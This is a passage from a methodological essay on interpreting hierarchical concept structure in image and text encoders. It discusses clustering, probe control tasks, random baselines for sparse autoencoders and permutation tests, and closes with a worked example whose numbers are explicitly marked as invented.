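This explanation has limits, because inconsistency can arise without a generative language model. BioCLIP 2, an image-text encoder specialised in biology, contains no such model, yet it chose the right species for 95.9% of iNaturalist animals and the whole path for only 41.8%. The questions also test scientific ranks more than everyday categories. A model may fail to place blue jays in the order Passeriformes and still identify them as birds. The results therefore don't conflict with the experiments of Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues, in which language models applied everyday words such as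 "bird" to pictures without having been trained to use those words on images.

GPT-4o needs a different explanation, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge. It classifies plants almost perfectly when given their names, yet it often gets the class wrong from photographs of plants whose species it has chosen correctly. This should be rare if it always identified the species first and then worked out the class. It may use the picture to judge each level separately. But the species question lists four species names, including the correct one, and the class question doesn't list them. GPT-4o may be able to pick the right name from a list without being able to produce it unaided. Asking for the species first, without options, and then for the class would help tell these explanations apart.

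The newer open models in the study were not consistently better. Qwen3-VL 32B got the whole path right more often than Qwen2.5-VL 32B for iNaturalist animals (32.4% vs. 26.9%) but less often for plants (19.2% vs. 24.6%). The only proprietary model Tan and colleagues tested was GPT-4o, released in 2024, so their results may not apply to current proprietary models.

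## How can a hierarchy in the model be told from one made by the method?

A recovered hierarchy may come from the clustering algorithm, the probe, the photographs or the reference taxonomy instead of the model. Each explanation needs its own check, and ruling out one does little to rule out the others.

### Clustering always returns a tree

The clustering method of Schwalbe and colleagues produces a tree whether or not the classes form a hierarchy. The cophenetic correlation measures how well the tree fits the distances that went into it. If $d_{ij}$ is the distance between classes $i$ and $j$, and $t_{ij}$ is the height in the tree at which they first share a cluster, it is the ordinary correlation between the two over all pairs:

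$$c=\frac{\sum_{i<j}(d_{ij}-\bar d)(t_{ij}-\bar t)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i<j}(d_{ij}-\bar d)^2\;\sum_{i<j}(t_{ij}-\bar t)^2}}.$$

The table shows this calculation for two invented sets of distances. Each distance in the hierarchical set is 1 minus the corresponding similarity in the earlier clustering example. In the unstructured set, all four classes are about equally far apart. The height of a merge is the average distance between the two clusters it joins.

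| Pair | Hierarchical: distance | Hierarchical: height | Unstructured: distance | Unstructured: height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labrador, corgi | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Labrador, cat | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Corgi, cat | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Labrador, truck | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Corgi, truck | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Cat, truck | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

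The cophenetic correlation is 0.997 for the hierarchical distances and 0.79 for the unstructured ones. The second value is high even though the tree reflects noise. The algorithm always merges the closest clusters, and it pairs cat with truck only because the distance between them, 0.49, is slightly smaller than the average of 0.515 between cat and the two dogs. A high correlation is easier to get with few classes, because a tree of four classes has three heights to fit six distances, while a tree of 100 classes has 99 heights to fit 4,950. The score should therefore be compared with a null baseline, such as the cophenetic correlation for the same number of random vectors.

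A single large gap between two groups can also produce a high correlation. If animals are far from vehicles but all animals are equally far from each other, the tree fits well overall even though its branches within the animals are arbitrary. Computing the correlation separately within each large branch would reveal this. Even a tree that fits well within every branch may group the photographs by background rather than by concept.

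### The probe may have memorised the taxonomy

If a probe reads an animal's family from an activation with 95% accuracy, the activation may contain the family. Alternatively, it may contain only the species, with the probe having memorised which family each species belongs to.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They trained probes on ELMo, an early text model, to predict each word's part of speech from 45 options. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can solve this task only by identifying the word and memorising its label. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

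| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the larger network would have been almost as accurate with meaningless labels. Reducing it to 10 hidden units made it much more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the usual way to constrain such probes, didn't reliably help.

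Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy, which matters for claims about whether general concepts come first. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, and therefore to memorise its label.

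For a taxonomy, the control task would assign each species to a random family and keep the family sizes the same. If the probe does nearly as well on the random families, its success on the real ones isn't evidence for or against a hierarchy, because an activation that clearly identifies the species makes any grouping of species easy to learn. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a similar objection. Its method, which probes a language model through prompts, scored 74% on a control task, only 20 points below its score on the real one. That gap made it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper explains that control tasks rely on the assumption that the model's representations don't contain the information needed to solve them, which can be false.

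If researchers suspect that a probe is using a particular shortcut, they can control for it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether transplanting an activation from a text model's reasoning steps would succeed. Success was more common for earlier steps, so a probe could have done well by detecting the position. One of the controls therefore shuffled the real labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main results did better on the real labels, with an AUC 0.28 higher on average for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 higher for Qwen 2.5 7B. For animals, the equivalent would be shuffling families only among species photographed in similar surroundings. A probe that still did better on the real labels must be using more than the background.

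Testing on new concepts rules out memorisation more directly. If labradors are missing from the probe's training data, the probe can't have memorised that they are dogs. The random-label control is then no longer useful, because random labels for other breeds carry no information about labradors. But the probe could still succeed on the real labels because labradors look like golden retrievers. A stricter test would leave out a whole branch, for example by fitting a rule for getting from child to parent on vehicles and furniture and testing it on animals. Sakata and colleagues did something similar when they fitted their rule on some continents and tested it on others. Success would show that the relation can be read across branches, but not that the model uses it.

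### The structure may come from the input or the architecture

Even a probe with a perfect score may be detecting something that was already in the image. Karki and colleagues faced this problem when they trained probes to predict the length of written words from images of them. Longer words take up more space, so a probe could succeed without information about letters. They replaced each word with a blank rectangle of the same size, trained the probe again, and subtracted the new score from the original.

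For a taxonomy, the corresponding checks use raw pixels and an untrained encoder. Nguyen and colleagues found that both have only about half as many violations of WordNet's hierarchy as their shuffled nulls, so a hierarchy in CLIP's embeddings is evidence of learning only to the extent that it matches WordNet better than these two baselines do. Even improvement after training doesn't prove that CLIP learned the general categories. It may have learned to ignore lighting and camera angle, which would make the similarities already in the pictures easier to detect.

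The same question arises for sparse autoencoders, whose features look meaningful even when the underlying network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained top-k autoencoders on activations from Pythia text models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average and spread. A language model wrote a description of each feature from the texts that activated it most. It then judged, from the description alone, whether the words highlighted in other texts had activated the feature.

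For the largest of these models, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. A control that gave every occurrence of a word a fresh random vector scored close to chance. The scores differed for the smallest models. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier studies that found clear differences in a one-layer text model and in models that play chess.

Their explanation is that text is already sparse, and random weights preserve much of that sparsity. If an input $x$ is a sum of a few directions from a large set, with strengths $z$ and some noise, then multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives

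$$x=Dz+\varepsilon\quad\Rightarrow\quad Wx=(WD)z+W\varepsilon.$$

The directions change from the columns of $D$ to those of $WD$, but the strengths stay the same, so an autoencoder can still look for the new directions. A random network also produces similar activations each time it receives the word "dog", and a feature that responds only to "dog" is very easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how many different words activated each feature. This number grew in the later layers of trained networks, while most features in random networks kept responding to only one or a few words. An untrained image encoder could similarly yield a feature for blue backgrounds, which a researcher might mistake for a "sea animal" feature.

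Heap and colleagues claim only that average interpretability scores can't establish that autoencoders find something in trained networks. Later work has found measures that do separate trained networks from random ones. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), features from a random GPT-2 again got high interpretability scores, but they did not reappear when the researchers retrained the autoencoder from a different random start. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) measures how unevenly an autoencoder's directions are spread. The directions were clearly uneven for a trained model at all ten layers and almost perfectly even for a random copy, although this result comes from a single pair of models. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for concepts in a model's individual activation values, without an autoencoder. It found none of 175 concepts in random versions of Qwen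 3.5 4B and Gemma 3 4B, and 11 in a random Mistral 7B. All three random models still scored between 0.60 and 0.68 on a measure where 0.50 is chance, so even this method needs an untrained baseline.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. They trained autoencoders on two text models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, with either the encoder or the decoder fixed at random values. In a softer version, the decoder's directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. This version scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a normal autoencoder. For changing facts in the model's answers, it scored 0.73 and the normal autoencoder scored 0.72.

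Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these scores can't show that features are meaningful. But the softer version is far from random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a concept that training finds useful ($0.8^2+0.6^2=1$), while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The completely fixed versions are therefore better evidence of what randomness can achieve. With completely fixed directions, the score for changing facts fell to around 0.6, and with a fixed random encoder, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7 for interpretability. On another test, however, the best single feature identified a concept such as a text's topic or sentiment with 70% accuracy, whether the decoder was fixed or trained.

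A similar test would be useful for recovered hierarchies. Researchers could build one co-activation graph from an autoencoder with fixed random directions and another from an untrained encoder, then count the arrows in each. Grandien and colleagues' random baseline used randomly chosen images, features and arrows from the same trained autoencoders. It can show that the arrows in a graph are better than arbitrary ones, but not whether the encoder had to be trained to produce them.

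### The reference taxonomy may do the work

Shuffling the taxonomy and recomputing every parent shows how much of a score comes from averaging alone, but the number of shuffles matters. If $b$ of $m$ shuffled taxonomies score at least as well as the real one, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{b+1}{m+1}.$$

The p-value from a permutation test with five shuffles can't be lower than 1/6, even if the real taxonomy beats all of them. Nguyen and colleagues used five, but trained CLIP was about 60 standard deviations better than its null, so more shuffles would hardly have changed their conclusion. A smaller effect would need hundreds of shuffles.

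A complete shuffle is also a weak baseline. If an encoder separates animals from vehicles and has no other structure, WordNet will still fit it better than a shuffled taxonomy that mixes the two. Shuffling only among the animals tests whether WordNet's finer levels improve the fit.

Comparing rival taxonomies tests whether the researcher's categories are the right ones. Schwalbe and colleagues used three, which protects against the quirks of any one database. But people made all three taxonomies, which share many of their broad divisions. A more informative rival would have the same shape as the zoological taxonomy but group the animals by habitat. If the habitat taxonomy outperforms shuffled versions of itself by as much as the zoological one does, the data can't show which of the two the encoder follows.

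Appearance is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because members of a category usually look alike. Useful test cases are those where appearance and category point to different groupings, such as a dolphin, which looks like a shark but is a mammal, like a cow. If the embedding for dolphin is closer to cow than to shark, appearance can't easily explain it. An embedding closer to shark doesn't rule out a hierarchy, since the encoder may have a group such as "sea animals" instead of "mammals". Bats and birds provide a similar test, while pugs and greyhounds test whether the encoder groups members of a category that look different.

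A single pair proves little, since dolphins and sharks also share a background of blue water. With many pairs, researchers could fit

$$\text{similarity}=\beta_0+\beta_1\,(\text{same category})+\beta_2\,(\text{visual likeness})$$

and see whether $\beta_1$ stays above zero. Visual likeness could come from human ratings or from DINOv2's embeddings. DINOv2 may have learned some of the categories from images alone, however, so controlling for its similarities could remove part of the effect that the researchers want to measure. A positive $\beta_1$ also doesn't show that the encoder learned the category from pictures, because captions that use "mammal" for both dolphins and cows could bring the two together.

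### The result may not repeat

Training an autoencoder starts from random numbers, and a different start can lead to different features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* estimates how likely each feature is to reappear in a new training run. In layer 4 of GPT-2, 34% to 39% of features almost always reappeared and 9% to 22% almost never did, depending on the size of the dictionary.

A hierarchy is less stable than its features, because each link depends on both a parent and a child. If 39% of features are stable, and a parent's stability is unrelated to its child's, both features will be stable in only about 15% of links. The true figure may well be higher, since features for common concepts are probably more stable than average.

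Grandien and colleagues got graphs with similar counts from their three training runs, and conclude that the learned structures don't depend on the run. For the ordinary autoencoder, the number of parents averaged 225, with a standard deviation of 16. Similar counts aren't quite enough to support that conclusion, because two graphs could each have 225 parents and not share any. A better test would match the features of two autoencoders by the images that activate them, and then report how many arrows occur in both graphs.

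Comparing designs also requires repeated training. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) trained each of four versions of the nested dictionary three times, so one can check whether the differences between versions are larger than the differences between runs of the same version.

Other choices should be varied along with the seed. Schwalbe and colleagues report that different image samples changed their trees very little, at most swapping a class's nearest and second-nearest siblings. Text embeddings also depend on the wording around the class name, so a result for "image of a truck" should also hold for "a photo of a truck". The threshold for drawing an arrow is another arbitrary choice. Grandien and colleagues found that raising it made the graphs much smaller but left the comparison between designs largely unchanged.

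Repeating the analysis on new samples of photographs helps rule out groupings that arise by chance, but not those caused by bias in the photographs. If most photographs of deer and birds have a forest in the background, the method will group deer and birds together in every sample.

### The method may be unable to find a hierarchy

An empty graph could mean that the model has no hierarchy or that the method can't detect one. To tell these apart, researchers can create data with a known structure and check whether the method recovers it.

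Korznikov and colleagues tested whether autoencoders recover individual features that are known in advance. They generated artificial activations, each with 100 numbers and made by combining about 20 of 3,200 random directions. They set each autoencoder to the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When all directions were equally common, the top-k autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs, including the nested dictionary, explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions, and one of them found only 3. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real data, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. The top-k design recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

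This is good evidence that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without finding the directions that produced them. That would be a particular problem for hierarchies, because specific concepts such as "labrador" are rarer than general ones such as "dog", so the autoencoder would miss the child concepts first. But whether an autoencoder finds the true directions depends heavily on the set-up. In a different artificial test, Heap and colleagues recovered them almost perfectly, provided the autoencoder had enough features and the sparsity penalty was in the right range.

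The directions in Korznikov's main test were also independent of each other, so there was no hierarchy to find. A test for hierarchies would make each child feature active only when its parent is, which *SynthSAEBench* allows. Suppose the data contain 10 parents with 5 children each, and the method returns 60 parent-child links, of which 40 are correct. It has then found 80% of the 50 true links, and a third of the links it returned are false. The same features with the parent-child links removed would serve as a null, since any links the method found there would be false.

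Artificial activations may not resemble real ones. Most represent each concept as a single direction and are simple sums of those directions, so a method could pass the test and still fail on a model that stores concepts differently. Training a small model on a planted hierarchy is more realistic. Nguyen and colleagues did something close to this by training a small CLIP on captions whose level they controlled. A further experiment could use captions that give labradors and teapots the same made-up general name. A method that finds hierarchies in the model should recover this odd category, while a method that depends on WordNet or on appearance should miss it. Success with a small model still wouldn't guarantee that the method works on a large one trained on millions of ordinary captions.

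### Checking one claim

The claim that an image-text encoder places "vehicle" above "truck" combines two claims, that the encoder groups trucks with other vehicles and that it represents "vehicle" as the more general concept.

To test the grouping, the researcher averages the image embeddings of cars, buses, trains, boats and bicycles, leaving out trucks so that the average can't be close to them merely because it contains them. The score is the share of 200 non-vehicle classes that are less similar to this average than trucks are, and the researcher sets a pass mark of 95% before looking at the results. To test the direction, the researcher uses Alper and Averbuch-Elor's method to check whether "vehicle" is closer than "truck" to the embedding of an empty caption.

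The checks run in the order below, starting with whether the test works at all, because a test that can't detect a planted group makes the other results hard to interpret. **All the numbers are invented.**

| Step | Invented result | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Run the test on artificial embeddings with and without a vehicle group | Passes in 94 of 100 cases with the group and 3 of 100 without | The test can detect a group |
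| 2. Run it on the real encoder | Trucks beat 198 of 200 classes (99%) | Above the pass mark |
| 3. Replace the other vehicles with random sets of classes, 999 times | 4 sets score 99% or more | $p=5/1000=0.005$, so the choice of classes matters |
| 4. Use raw pixels and an untrained encoder | 71% and 74% | The pictures supply part of the grouping, and training adds to it |
| 5. Compare cases where category and appearance disagree | Trucks have a similarity of 0.70 with shipping containers and 0.48 with gondolas | Appearance outweighs category here |
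| 6. Repeat with new samples of photographs | Passes in 97 of 100 samples | The grouping is stable |
| 7. Test the direction with 20 phrasings | "Vehicle" is closer to the empty caption in 13 | Weak evidence that "vehicle" is more general |

If the claim had come from a clustering tree, the researcher would also need the cophenetic correlation of the vehicle branch and of random vectors. If it had come from a probe, the researcher would need a control task and a test on vehicles not in the training data.

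With these results, the researcher could say that the encoder groups trucks with other vehicles and that training strengthens the grouping. The shipping containers suggest that the group depends partly on shape, so the researcher would need to test more such pairs before calling it "vehicles" rather than "large boxy things on roads". There is little evidence that "vehicle" sits above "truck", because guessing would get about 10 of the 20 phrasings right and the phrasings are too similar to count as independent tests. The researcher would still need the asymmetric removal test to claim that a multimodal language model built on this encoder uses "vehicle" to recognise trucks.
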